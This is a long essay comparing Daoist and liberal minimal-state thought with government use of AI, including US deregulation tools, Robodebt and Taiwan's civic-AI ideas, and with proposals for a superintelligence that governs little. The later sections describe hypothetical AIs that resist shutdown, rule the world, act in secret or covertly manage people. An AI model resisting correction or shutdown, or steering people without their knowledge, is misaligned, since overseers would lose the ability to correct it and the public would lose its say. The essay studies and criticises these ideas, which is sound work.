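A minimal state does little, but it acts through law. It has to define theft and fraud, hear evidence, decide who broke an agreement and make the loser pay. People need to know the rules in advance, and the more they own and trade, the more rules they will need. The received text of chapter 57 warns against multiplying laws, and a reader who prefers the Guodian wording would still have to account for chapter 17, where the ruler is sparing with words.

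The sage and the liberal minimal state treat debts differently. In chapter 79 of the Daodejing, the sage holds the left half of a tally, which proves that someone owes him something, but he does not press for payment. Nozick's state enforces only the claims that people choose to bring, so a person living under it may be as forgiving as he likes. But the state must be ready to collect for every creditor who is less forgiving than the sage. A Daoist would expect people in such a state to keep close track of what others owe them.

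The two also differ on wealth, since the way of heaven in chapter 77 of the *Laozi* favours those with too little. Nozick held that a holding is just if people acquired it by just steps, however unequal the result, and that a state may not redistribute it to fit a preferred pattern. The *Laozi* doesn't say that a ruler should seize the surplus of the rich, and it mostly criticises what rulers themselves take. Still, a follower of chapter 77 could not accept a few great estates surrounded by hungry tenants, as in the early Han, just because every sale had been voluntary.

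For these reasons Rodríguez Carreiro finds the closest Chinese match to classical liberalism in Huang-Lao, which accepted public law. In the *Huangdi Sijing*, a set of Huang-Lao texts from the Mawangdui tomb, law comes from the dao, and the ruler who lays it down does not dare to break it. He should lower taxes, open restricted forests and lakes to the people, respect their customs and avoid aggressive war. The fifteenth chapter of the *Huainanzi* compares a cruel ruler to a tiger that has sprouted wings and treats removing him by force as plainly right, which Huang Sheng would have rejected.

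The *Huainanzi* resembles the liberal minimal state more closely than anything in the *Laozi* does, both in policy and in the idea that law binds the ruler. It matches less closely on the reason for restraint, because its law protects an order that comes from the dao or from what suits people in general, and no individual can invoke it as his own. The remedy for misrule also differs. In the *Huainanzi*'s main example, a better ruler hears that a neighbouring king is mistreating his people and marches in to replace him, while sparing the inhabitants. The mistreated people therefore depend on another ruler with an army available to help them.

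## Governments that use AI to do less or to be noticed less

A government can seem light because it has few rules, or because officials or software apply its many rules in the background, where people rarely notice them. A barber whose state has just cut its training requirement has less to comply with, though she has to find out what changed. A father may receive child benefit without applying, but the benefit has as many conditions as before, and the state needs more information about him to check them. Governments now use AI and simpler software both to cut rules and to make them less noticeable.

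### Software that looks for rules to repeal

In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained a presentation about an AI tool for cutting US federal regulations from DOGE, the "Department of Government Efficiency", which Elon Musk had led at the start of President Trump's second term. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, the software looked for regulations that the law no longer required, and the presentation claimed that 100,000 of more than 200,000 could be cut. Thubron's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* gives the deadline as the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, in January 2026. Agency staff would review the suggestions first. The housing department used the tool on 1,083 sections of its regulations, and an employee there said that it had sometimes misread the law, which is a serious fault in a tool that selects rules by whether the law requires them.

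More is known about SweetREX, a tool that DOGE presented to the same department that summer. Its developers programmed it to find rules that imposed costs on private businesses, limited innovation or used racial classifications, according to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, the AI recommended keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, lawyers reviewed the recommendations, and staff made the final decision. But the instructions made elimination "the default case" and asked anyone who disagreed to write down why. An official with a long spreadsheet and a deadline would therefore find it much easier to delete a rule than to keep it.

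It is unclear whether the department repealed anything because of SweetREX. *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, lists 646 deregulatory actions and five significant new regulations across the government. Only 218 of the 646 changed the federal code. *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, finds that most of those 218 were housekeeping. The agriculture department, for example, took credit for deleting rules for tobacco programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years before. One action can remove many sections, so 218 isn't directly comparable with 100,000, but these actions clearly didn't repeal half the code.

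The centre did find a substantial fall in new regulation. Agencies issued 43 economically significant rules in 2025, down from 129 the year before, although the last year of an outgoing administration is usually busy. Issuing fewer rules doesn't require AI. Cao Shen avoided new measures by serving strong liquor to officials who came to advise him. Supporters still welcome the results, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Mid-year 2026* (2026) calls them "an experiment in administrative restraint". In July, Revell's *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations in push to save* (2026) reported that the administration's next plan targets 702 rules. That is ambitious by ordinary standards, but far fewer than were on the original list.

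The US Treasury has reported an AI tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents for rescinding them, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Transportation Department plans to use Google's Gemini to write rules. Its general counsel, quoted in Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026), thinks a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. If AI makes rules as easy to write as to repeal, there is no particular reason to expect fewer of them.

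### Virginia's count

In 2022 Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin told agencies to cut their regulatory requirements by a quarter. The state counted what its regulations said people "shall" or "must" do, or must not do, and found 335,511 requirements. By January 2026, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026), the number had fallen to 215,727, a cut of 35.7%.

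The reduction of nearly 120,000 requirements includes partial credit for requirements that agencies loosened but kept. When the cosmetology board cut mandatory training from 1,500 hours to 1,000, for example, it counted as a third of a repeal. The housing and transportation departments account for more than three quarters of the total reduction. Much of the housing department's share seems to come from the building code, where officials estimated how much cheaper their changes would make a new house and converted the saving into a percentage. Other agencies dropped long technical standards that they had stopped enforcing and nobody was following, so removing them would have had no noticeable effect.

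AI did little of the cutting. Youngkin didn't launch an AI pilot until July 2025. His spokesman said then that AI had played no role in the initial 25% cut, the Royal Examiner reported. At most, it contributed to the remaining 11 percentage points or so.

The pilot's method was more careful than the federal one. Bull, who directed the office in charge, describes it in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*. The AI compared each regulation with the statute behind it, separated what the statute required from what the agency had chosen to add, and flagged anything that seemed to have no legal basis. It also estimated costs and benefits, taking about 20 seconds for a rough estimate and 15 to 20 minutes when it searched for studies. When it found no source, it guessed and labelled the guess. Officials got a "heat map" of the rules with high costs and low benefits, along with comparisons to other states,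 and then decided what to change.

In Bull's example of such a comparison, Wyoming requires half as much training for a job as Virginia does "without any evidence of poor results", so Virginia should consider whether it requires too much. That is a reasonable prompt to investigate, but the absence of evidence would not mean much. Wyoming has few people, so it would have few botched jobs and complaints even if the shorter training were worse.

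Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, ended the pilot after less than a year. Her order of 30 June 2026, *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026), rescinds Youngkin's order and all guidance on the AI project. But it keeps the review of every regulation every four years and the principle that regulation should involve "the least possible intrusion" into citizens' lives.

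### Does an unnecessary rule look different from a useful one?

Both programmes selected rules mainly by their cost and legal basis, but a rule that is expensive and not required by statute can still achieve its purpose. An expert quoted in Government Executive (2025) said that AI tools will not generally settle whether a regulation is working. AI has improved greatly since then, and a better model might well find evidence that officials had missed. But it could not find evidence that nobody had collected, and many agencies have never checked what their old rules achieve.

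Skerry, writing for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes any use of AI in federal rulemaking, raises two objections. The first is that AI invents facts and misreads long documents, an objection that will weaken as the models improve. The second is that officials should make the value judgements, such as how much clean air is worth or whether a business practice is wrong enough to forbid. This objection is stronger because it would apply even to a system that made no factual errors. But it is an objection to letting the AI decide, and Bull also leaves the decision to officials. Skerry and Bull disagree about how much an official really decides when the AI has drawn up the list.

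Courts may force agencies to answer that question. In American law, repealing a rule is a form of rulemaking, so the agency has to give reasons. In *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee 2026), former officials warn that judges could overturn decisions if nobody can explain how the AI contributed to them. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse 2026) reports similar worries about deregulation in particular.

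All of this differs somewhat from what chapter 57 of the *Laozi* recommends. According to the chapter, prohibitions make people poorer, and someone who took its whole argument seriously would also look for rules that provoke the conduct they forbid. The American tools search for rules that cost businesses money. Some rules are open to both objections, but the housing department's regulations also include a ban on sex discrimination in mortgage assistance. Repealing that ban would reduce the burden on lenders and leave some borrowers to deal with them alone, much as low taxes under the early Han left tenants to deal with their landlords.

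### Services without an application

Since 2015 most parents of children born in Austria have not had to apply for family allowance. The registry office that records the birth passes the details to the tax office, which checks whether the family qualifies and pays. If something is missing, such as a bank account number, the tax office writes to the parents. Estonia introduced a similar service in 2019. Once parents register a birth, the Social Insurance Board works out which benefits they qualify for and sends them an offer, but unlike in Austria, they have to confirm it online.

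These services probably help most the people who would otherwise have missed out because they were exhausted, read the language badly or didn't know that the benefit existed. They also show how a government can be less noticeable without doing less. The Austrian state now does work that parents used to do, which is possible only because its offices share records. Families whose lives do not fit the records, for instance because a child was born abroad, still have to apply, and they may find it harder if few other people remember how.

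The extra step in Estonia is useful, even if it looks slightly inefficient. A parent who has to confirm an offer sees the information the state holds about her and can correct it before any money is paid. In Austria, she might find a mistake only when a payment failed to arrive or the tax office asked for one back.

Officials in mainland China promote similar services, largely for business subsidies, under the name *mian shen ji xiang*, "enjoy it without applying". Under another of their slogans, inspections should be everywhere but never disturb anyone without cause. In practice this means fewer visits and more remote monitoring. Calling such a system *wuwei er zhi*, "governing by non-action", would not make it Daoist, because the phrase comes from the Confucian *Analects*. Constant monitoring also involves a good deal of government activity, even if inspectors seldom visit.

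Unnoticed enforcement is harder to defend than unnoticed help. In New South Wales, AI checks roadside photographs for drivers holding phones, and a person reviews the suspicious ones before anyone is fined. In late 2020 the state removed the warning signs around its mobile speed cameras. Fines rose steeply, drivers were furious, and the government put the signs back about two years later. Hidden cameras may deter speeding everywhere because drivers don't know where they are. But a sign lets a driver slow down at once, and without one the driver may speed past the same camera every morning for two weeks before the first fine arrives by post.

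### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly an automatic system can go wrong when the people it affects cannot see how it works. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and used simple arithmetic, not AI. It was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare because they had not declared all their earnings.

Claimants reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only a total for a longer period, often a year. The scheme spread that total evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. For example, a student might have earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six, correctly reporting no income. Spread over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings would average A$500 a fortnight. She would appear to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits, and would receive a demand for money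 she did not owe.

Before the scheme, staff investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for records. Under the scheme, claimants had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The department greatly reduced its own work by transferring it to people who were much less able to do it. At the height of the scheme, it started about 20,000 reviews in a week, as many as it had previously done in a year.

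People noticed the letters but not the averaging behind them. Each person saw only one debt, and many assumed the mistake was their own. From 2017 some tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Their decisions were not public, and the department did not appeal, though an appeal would have brought the question into the open. In November 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. The following year it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel" and heard from families who connected it with suicides.

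Not every automatic payment will end like this. When an Austrian family allowance goes wrong, parents are usually left without money they were expecting, so they notice and complain. Robodebt made people with little money prove they did not owe the debts. Ministers and officials kept it going after they were warned that it was unlawful, and its concealment greatly weakened those warnings.

### Audrey Tang's local systems

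Audrey Tang, a programmer who served as Taiwan's digital minister until 2024, traces their anarchism to the stories of Laozi and Zhuangzi, whom they describe as opponents of hierarchical power. Tang began reading the *Laozi* at five, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Audrey Tang on the Technology of Democracy (Ep. 106)*. In one interview, Tang explains "doing without doing" as setting up the right conditions instead of designing everything in advance. Tang calls their mild anarchism "conservative" because it does not destroy any existing institution. Tang was born with a heart defect and learned Daoist breathing at about four to keep from fainting, so Daoism was not mainly a political theory for them.

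The China Story's *The Dao of Crisis* connects Tang with the old dispute over whether Daoist government is anarchist or paternalist. It suggests that the answer may depend on whether one looks at the empty space inside a pot or at the clay that shapes it. Polis, the discussion software that Taiwan used in 2015 to settle how to regulate Uber, leaves much to its users but also does much to shape their discussions. Participants vote on one another's statements, the software highlights those that opposing groups both support, and nobody tells participants what to conclude. However, the designers left out a reply button to prevent quarrels, and that choice affects every discussion.

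Tang now promotes a programme for "civic AI" called the 6-Pack of Care. It proposes many small AI systems, each looking after a particular place or community, instead of one powerful system. Tang compares them to *kami*, the local spirits of Japanese Shinto, because the guardian of a river has no ambition to run the forest. Limits on resources, expiry dates and agreements not to expand would keep each system small, and it would need fresh democratic approval to take on anything new. The ethics comes largely from the political theorist Joan Tronto's work on care. The *Laozi* has had some influence on Tang's outlook, but the design draws more on other sources.

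It also departs from chapter 17, since Tang wants people to notice these systems, see how an AI used what they told it, object, and have mistakes put right. Tang argues that if AI made all our decisions, even good ones, our ability to govern ourselves would waste away, as if we had sent robots to the gym to exercise for us. The approach can also lead to more rules. When Taiwan asked citizens what to do about fraudulent advertisements that used faked celebrities, they backed digital signatures for advertisers and liability for platforms, and the legislature passed new requirements within months.

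Critics doubt that small systems would stay small. An AI that seeks more resources will tend to outgrow one that stops at "enough", so a single exception could upset the arrangement. Tang replies that this is true where attack is easier than defence, and that societies should work to make defence easier. That may be possible for fraud and disinformation, where Taiwan has some experience, but it is unproven against a rival far more capable than the systems defending against it. The programme also assumes that each local AI already does what its community wants. But a community can want something terrible, such as using its AI to keep its own members obedient and cut off from outside. The neighbouring systems would then have to either leave those people without help or exceed the limits meant to make the systems safe.

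## Proposals for a superintelligence that governs little

Audrey Tang hopes that many small AI systems can keep one another small. Most designs for a restrained superintelligence instead assume that one system will be able to overpower all the others, and so give it very little to do. Several of these designs resemble the sage-ruler, but only Eric Schwitzgebel's openly draws on Daoism. The others come from libertarian political theory, fear of dangerous technology or, in the oldest case, one man's dislike of having others act on his behalf.

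### Earlier ideas

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In it, a good superintelligence sets up a world with better rules and then fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were". When people no longer need it, it folds up and vanishes. Yudkowsky explained that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to do things for him.

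This AI would be even less noticeable than the ruler in chapter 17 of the *Laozi*, who stays in office. But if the AI's rules really worked like laws of nature, nobody could disobey them, so choosing them would be a far greater use of power than anything a king could do by issuing orders, which people can disobey.

Yudkowsky also wrote that he was "barred" from programming this vision into an AI, because he thought programmers should not impose their own values on everyone else. He thought the AI should work out what humanity would want if people had thought their values through, and then rewrite itself accordingly. It would fade away only if those values supported that. Hanson answered that this was still Yudkowsky's preference, however abstract, and that many people would see an attempt to put the world under such an AI as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who volunteers to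 divide a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it. That is a good defence of his motives, but Hanson was worried about people who had never agreed to give him that role.

Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposes a temporary guardian, the AI Nanny, that would hold back dangerous technologies while people decided what kind of future they wanted. It would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, so its rule would not be minimal. Goertzel, who says he hates bosses, compares the Nanny to government, which he finds offensive but necessary.

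Goertzel did give the Nanny some limits. It would have to cede control within 200 years, a number he admits is somewhat arbitrary, and it would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Both limits are weaker than they look. The Nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, so people might never get it back. It also would not have to tell anyone its plans, only predict that most people would not object. It could therefore act in secret, and a minority that objected to something popular would have little protection.

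In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagined a "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence with far fewer duties, as well as a "Protector God" that helps people while hiding from them. According to Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), a summary of the book's scenarios, the Gatekeeper interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence. People have helper robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and some people merge with machines, but this one prohibition leaves technological progress "forever stymied". In another of Tegmark's scenarios, a human surveillance state bans certain AI research and permanently halts progress towards superintelligence.

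### A night watchman for the Earth

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a forum post by a researcher who works on aligning AI with human intentions, is the fullest treatment of the idea. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, and "night-watchman" comes from Nozick's minimal state. The author wrote the post after visiting the research organisation Forethought for a week, and learned only afterwards that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022.

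The post assumes that the United States, China and perhaps others are racing towards superintelligence and will reach it within a year or two of AI becoming really important. It also assumes that researchers have learned to build AI they can trust. The author thinks the world would still be dangerous. If many people had powerful AI, a small group could release an engineered virus. If only one country had it, its rivals might start a nuclear war to avoid falling permanently behind. The major powers would therefore build an AI to keep the peace.

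This night watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary murders to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia attacked anyway, the night watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. It would either stop other countries from training rival superintelligences or audit those systems closely. Unlike Tegmark's Gatekeeper, it would keep improving itself, so it could safely allow other AIs to become more capable. It would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through agreed procedures such as a consensus of the major powers.

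The watchman has more duties than its name suggests. It would stop countries from claiming distant parts of space too early. The author imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gave up its claim to Canada in return for the rest of the galaxy. It should have no force today, because the signatories could not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving up. The watchman would also prevent AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent, and ban "underhanded" negotiating tactics such as extortion. One reader thought these extra duties would doom the plan, because no major power would willingly give up so much. They also thought the ban on early claims was unnecessary, since later powers would ignore a claim like England's, as most of the world ignored Spain and Portugal's division of newly discovered lands.

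### A night watchman for every star

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea beyond the solar system. It builds on a brief suggestion in a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China handle AI well together. In this scenario, as Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), people hand the "sovereignty layer" of government to trustworthy AIs in about 2040 and keep control of ordinary policy. The president would still run the country from day to day, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them in a coup.

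The supplement discusses settling other stars. If colonists conquered a neighbouring galaxy, it might take millions of years for others to find out and prepare a response, so the threat of punishment would not deter anyone. The supplement therefore suggests that every probe carry a night watchman to stop its colony from seizing others' resources.

Forethought adds that the watchman should stop anyone from destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. Destroying the universe may be physically impossible, but some physicists' theories allow for a "vacuum decay" that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all particles in its path. To prevent such disasters, the watchman would have to be strong enough to defeat everyone else in its colony, and any fast probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of the watchman. The colonists could govern themselves in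 all other matters.

The watchman could also enforce contracts when both sides asked it to. Suppose someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each agreed to devote some resources to what the other valued. If the one in Andromeda cheated, the one on Earth would keep the bargain for about two million years before the news arrived. Forethought suggests the watchman might also collect taxes for public goods. It might switch itself off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another, although nobody would then be there to prevent suffering inside them.

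| Design | Remit | Monitoring | Rival AIs | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Hold back dangerous technology; abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Worldwide, online and physical | Prevents those that threaten its goals | Hands over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |
| Gatekeeper | Prevent another superintelligence | Enough to detect attempts to build one | Forbids superintelligences | None |
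| Night watchman for the Earth | Prevent war, major catastrophes, permanent dictatorship, early claims to space and extortion | "Minimally intrusive" | Blocks or audits them | When the major powers agree |
| Night watchman on every probe | Protect property; prevent astronomical suffering and the destruction of the universe | "Fairly extensive" | Must share its aims or be unable to interfere | Perhaps when galaxies can no longer affect one another |

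Even a superintelligence that only protects property can make an unequal distribution permanent. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people can sell their claims to distant galaxies for assets on Earth, so those who are rich when superintelligence arrives may end up owning much of space. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares this to Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few buyers took control. It proposes forbidding people to sell their claims, or leaving most of space unallocated for now. A night watchman could enforce any of these schemes with the same restraint, so how lightly it ruled the poor would depend largely on who had decided what belonged to whom.

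### Why a narrow remit needs wide surveillance

A night-watchman AI must watch people more closely when the things it forbids are easy to hide and one failure would do great harm. The number of things it forbids matters less. Tanks gathering at a border are visible from space, but a small laboratory could make a dangerous virus, so an AI that forbade only biological weapons would still need to know what went on in a great many small laboratories. The night-watchman post guesses that this will not be very hard. That may be right, but "minimally intrusive" surveillance is only as unintrusive as the job allows, and preventing biological weapons could require a lot of intrusion.

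Rival AIs raise a similar problem. According to Alexander, *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide. A country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. But chips and training methods keep improving. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, almost anyone could be hiding one, and stopping that might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". The plan is to finish the difficult work before then. A permanent night watchman could not avoid the problem this way, though it might tolerate small rivals if it stayed far enough ahead of them. It could not be as tolerant of viruses, which can kill people without being intelligent.

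Forethought's version needs to be extraordinarily reliable, because Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be well below one. If *N* star systems each have a probability *p* of going rogue, the expected number of failures is *N* × *p*. Forethought envisages billions of galaxies with millions of inhabited systems each, so *N* is at least 10¹⁵ and *p* must be far below one in a million billion. Forethought accepts that the watchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in each system, but hopes it could leave individuals alone.

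The night watchman's power has to be equally out of proportion to its duties. Police in a minimal state need to be able to arrest burglars, but the night watchman for the Earth has to be able to defeat the armed forces of the United States or China, even as they invent new weapons. It therefore has to keep improving, and the post proposes letting it earn resources in the world economy to do so. It also has to resist being shut down without permission, because an AI that anyone could switch off would not deter anyone. Each power follows fairly reasonably from the duty to keep the peace, but together they would make it the most powerful institution in history. One reader could not believe in an AI that is "in charge of the world, but also really chill". Another thought that a global monopoly on violence came alarmingly close to global authoritarianism.

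The night watchman would rarely use its weapons, because hardly anyone would challenge it. The state in chapter 80 of the *Laozi* also owns weapons and never displays them. But the *Laozi* mostly attributes a quiet reign to a ruler with few desires and contented subjects. The night watchman's quiet reign would depend on everyone knowing that resistance is hopeless, which is closer to Han Fei.

AI inspectors would have an advantage over the police. One commenter on the post pointed out that someone could erase an AI's memory after a search and keep only its report on the weapons it was looking for, whereas a human inspector who finds love letters while looking for anthrax cannot forget them. Another commenter replied that people have good reason to distrust a promise to search for only one thing, and that later governments would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes. Erasing memories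 would keep an inspector from gossiping, but it would not keep anyone from changing the inspector's instructions. Forethought's support is conditional, and it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the watchman would enforce only its narrow code.

The remit might also grow. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, starts from the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that decisions belong at the lowest level that can make them effectively. The principle usually protects local government. But if a superintelligence does every task better than any human institution, the same principle becomes an argument for giving it every task, and Rost calls the resulting pressure "structural and unrelenting". Communities may still value governing themselves even when they do it worse, and Rost thinks good institutional design could keep the remit limited.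 Although nobody has built any of these systems, their proposed duties are already growing. The *AI 2040* supplement suggested a watchman to stop the theft of resources, and within weeks Forethought was considering having it enforce contracts and collect taxes.

### Who counts as the aggressor?

A night-watchman AI has to know who broke the peace before restoring it. One commenter objected that rules against starting violence are hard to make precise. If a man drags a squatter out of a house, for example, which of them is the aggressor depends on who owns the house. A libertarian therefore has to settle who owns what before identifying aggression, and an AI that polices countries has to settle which government has authority over which territory.

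The commenter asked what the night watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it would call the operation law enforcement and any armed resistance rebellion. The government in Taipei would call the operation an invasion. The AI cannot stay neutral, because it accepts Beijing's view if it lets the officers land and rejects that view if it stops them. The post's author would like the night watchman to prevent a Chinese attack, but suggests that an explicit exception for Taiwan might be sadly necessary to get China to sign.

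The paper compares such a bargain to the compromises in the US Constitution, including the one over the slave trade. The comparison is more troubling than the paper suggests, because that compromise protected the trade for another twenty years and the people it harmed had no seat at the convention. If the major powers negotiated the night watchman's duties, Taiwan might not have a seat either.

Even without an explicit exception, a ban on war would change who wins disputes. Another commenter noted that governments negotiate today with war as a possible last resort. If the night watchman removed that possibility, much would depend on what happened when talks failed. If everyone kept what they had, governments that already held disputed territory would have little reason to compromise.

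The post lists genocide within a single state among the catastrophes to prevent, but the AI would have difficulty deciding when one has begun. It leaves ordinary murders to national police, so it has to judge when a government's killings have stopped being ordinary. If it waits until nobody can dispute the numbers, many people will already be dead. If it acts earlier, it has to infer the government's intentions from speeches, arrests and deportations, which means following that country's politics closely. The persecuted group might also try to secede, and a neighbour might send troops to protect it. Those troops would be invading a sovereign state and rescuing people at the same time. The AI could keep them out and disarm the government itself, but doing so would decide a civil war.

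An AI that stopped only violence would have no reason to intervene against propaganda, even though a propaganda campaign could do more damage than a small war. One reader worried that a superintelligence under American or Chinese control would be used to disrupt the other country's culture. To stop such a campaign, the governing AI would have to separate persuasion from manipulation in everything people read, which would give it an influence over public opinion that few people would want it to have.

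The ban on underhanded negotiating tactics already leads in this direction. In the proposal's example, the United States must not pressure Muslim countries into signing a deal by threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad. Drawing them is legal in the United States, so the night watchman would be forbidding a threat to do something legal. That may be the right rule for blackmail, but most hard bargaining also involves threatening to do something legal, such as walking away.

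The task may still be possible without a neutral definition, since courts apply vague terms such as "reasonable force" all the time. The post suggests that a court-like body could settle unclear cases, or that the AI could simulate a panel of people and follow their decision. Another suggestion is for the AI to work out a fair bargain between the world's powers in proportion to their strength. That would largely settle the question of Taiwan in advance, because China is so much stronger. A panel seems better, but its decisions would be political, so who chose its members would matter a great deal.

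The alternative is to give the AI a narrower remit. A commenter who had independently thought of a "Guardian AI" would limit it to preventing rival superintelligences and self-replicating weapons, such as engineered viruses. These are much easier to define than aggression, and the AI would not have to judge borders or civil wars. But wars would continue, and the AI would need almost as much surveillance, because small laboratories and hidden computers are harder to find than armies.

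### Schwitzgebel's humble superintelligence

Schwitzgebel's *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) relies on an AI's character more than on a list of duties. Schwitzgebel sees a significant chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction and thinks designers could reduce the risk by making it humble, cautious and "multilateral".

A humble AI would recognise a significant chance that people who disagreed with it were right. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a philosophy professor teaching Kant, who could out-argue her students but can still admit that one of them may have understood a passage better than she has. If she finds this hard, she can imagine an expert who disagrees with her. Similarly, a superintelligence could imagine another superintelligence with the opposite view.

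Caution means that the AI often refrains from doing what it thinks best when that would be disruptive. It takes a small step, waits to see how others react, and then reconsiders. Schwitzgebel argues for this by considering actions that one agent can carry out alone. Even if 99% of people think such an action is a mistake, someone who disagrees can go ahead. Suppose there are 100 superintelligences, each with an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that some drastic action is a good idea. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If most of them had to agree first, the chance of a mistake would be practically zero, though it would be much higher if they were all copies of one system, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

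Before it acts, a multilateral AI seeks the approval of others, including people and AIs with different designs or goals. It may give them information and arguments, but it presents both sides fairly and does not manipulate them.

This proposal works best in a world with several superintelligences that can check one another, which is the kind of world a night watchman would try to prevent. Schwitzgebel adds that in such a world even a superintelligence often could not foresee the results of its actions, because predicting another system as complex as itself might require carrying out all of that system's reasoning. If he is right, greater intelligence would not remove the need for caution. A single dominant AI would have less reason to doubt its predictions and no equal to consult. But a night watchman could respond at once to a newly released virus, while an AI that took a small step and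 waited might be too late.

### Humans as wild animals

Schwitzgebel gives two precedents for his proposal, Edmund Burke's conservatism and Daoism. Burke reacted to the French Revolution by defending institutions that had proved themselves over time. As Schwitzgebel interprets the ancient Daoists, the patterns of the world, including life and death, are valuable in themselves, no finite set of rules can capture them, and it is better to appreciate things quietly and let them be. A Daoist superintelligence might therefore view humans "much as a nature lover views wild animals". It would let nature take its "sometimes painful course" without intervening for its own benefit or ours.

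This approach is closer to what Creel called contemplative Daoism than to the sage-ruler of the *Laozi*. The sage in chapter 3 makes sure people have enough to eat, whereas a nature lover who will not interfere lets a deer starve in a hard winter. The approach also fits badly with Forethought's plan, which depends on a precise set of rules for the AI to enforce.

A reader, Jared Harris, welcomed the humility but thought the Daoist attitude could be unstable. He understood humility as a social virtue that involves taking other people's ideas seriously and talking with them, which admiring a landscape does not require. Harris thought the AI might slide into preserving "natural beauty" even when people strongly disagreed, or into invisible manipulation. As an example of manipulation, he quoted the line from chapter 17 in which the people say they did it themselves. Schwitzgebel replied that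 he was "inclined to agree" with both points. An anonymous commenter, apparently also Harris, later called the Daoist path dangerous and argued that a sufficiently advanced AI could quite plausibly see humans as wild animals, which would give it almost unlimited licence to experiment on or manage them.

Harris's first worry is a strong one. Unlike Schwitzgebel's nature lover, who doesn't interfere, real nature lovers cull deer, fence off meadows and bring back wolves because they have an idea of how a wild place ought to be. The animals have no say in this. An AI that valued human life in its natural state might likewise have views about what was natural for us. If it saw death as one of the patterns worth preserving, it might quietly obstruct research into ageing. People in Tegmark's "Zookeeper" scenario feel like zoo animals and lament their fate, but people in a well-run nature reserve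 might never find out that anyone was managing them.

The charge of manipulation depends on how one reads chapter 17. Harris's example assumes a leader who did the work and let the people believe they had done it. Other readings are possible, but a designer who told an AI to follow the chapter without specifying a reading might get the manipulation Harris feared.

Schwitzgebel's own proposal contains a better answer to both worries. Unlike a person fencing a meadow where deer live, an AI governing people can ask them for permission. If it has to seek their approval and must not manipulate them, it cannot secretly manage them, however much it values wildness. The comparison with animals then becomes misleading, and the AI would have to talk much more than the ruler of chapter 17.

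## Whether people helped in secret did it themselves

Schwitzgebel's humble superintelligence would have to seek people's approval before it acted, whereas the Protector God in physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) helps people without telling them. This AI is practically omniscient and omnipotent, and it makes people as happy as it can using only interventions that leave them feeling in control of their own destiny. It hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. In some translations of chapter 17 of the *Laozi*, the people say "We did it ourselves", but it is not obvious that people living under a Protector God could truthfully say the same.

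### A god that passes for luck

The Protector God watches everyone closely and makes many changes too small to notice. Tegmark suggests that in the 1930s it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that looked like luck, or give people ideas for useful technologies while they slept. An inventor who woke up with such an idea might spend ten years turning it into a working machine. She would have built the machine herself, but she would be wrong to think the idea was hers.

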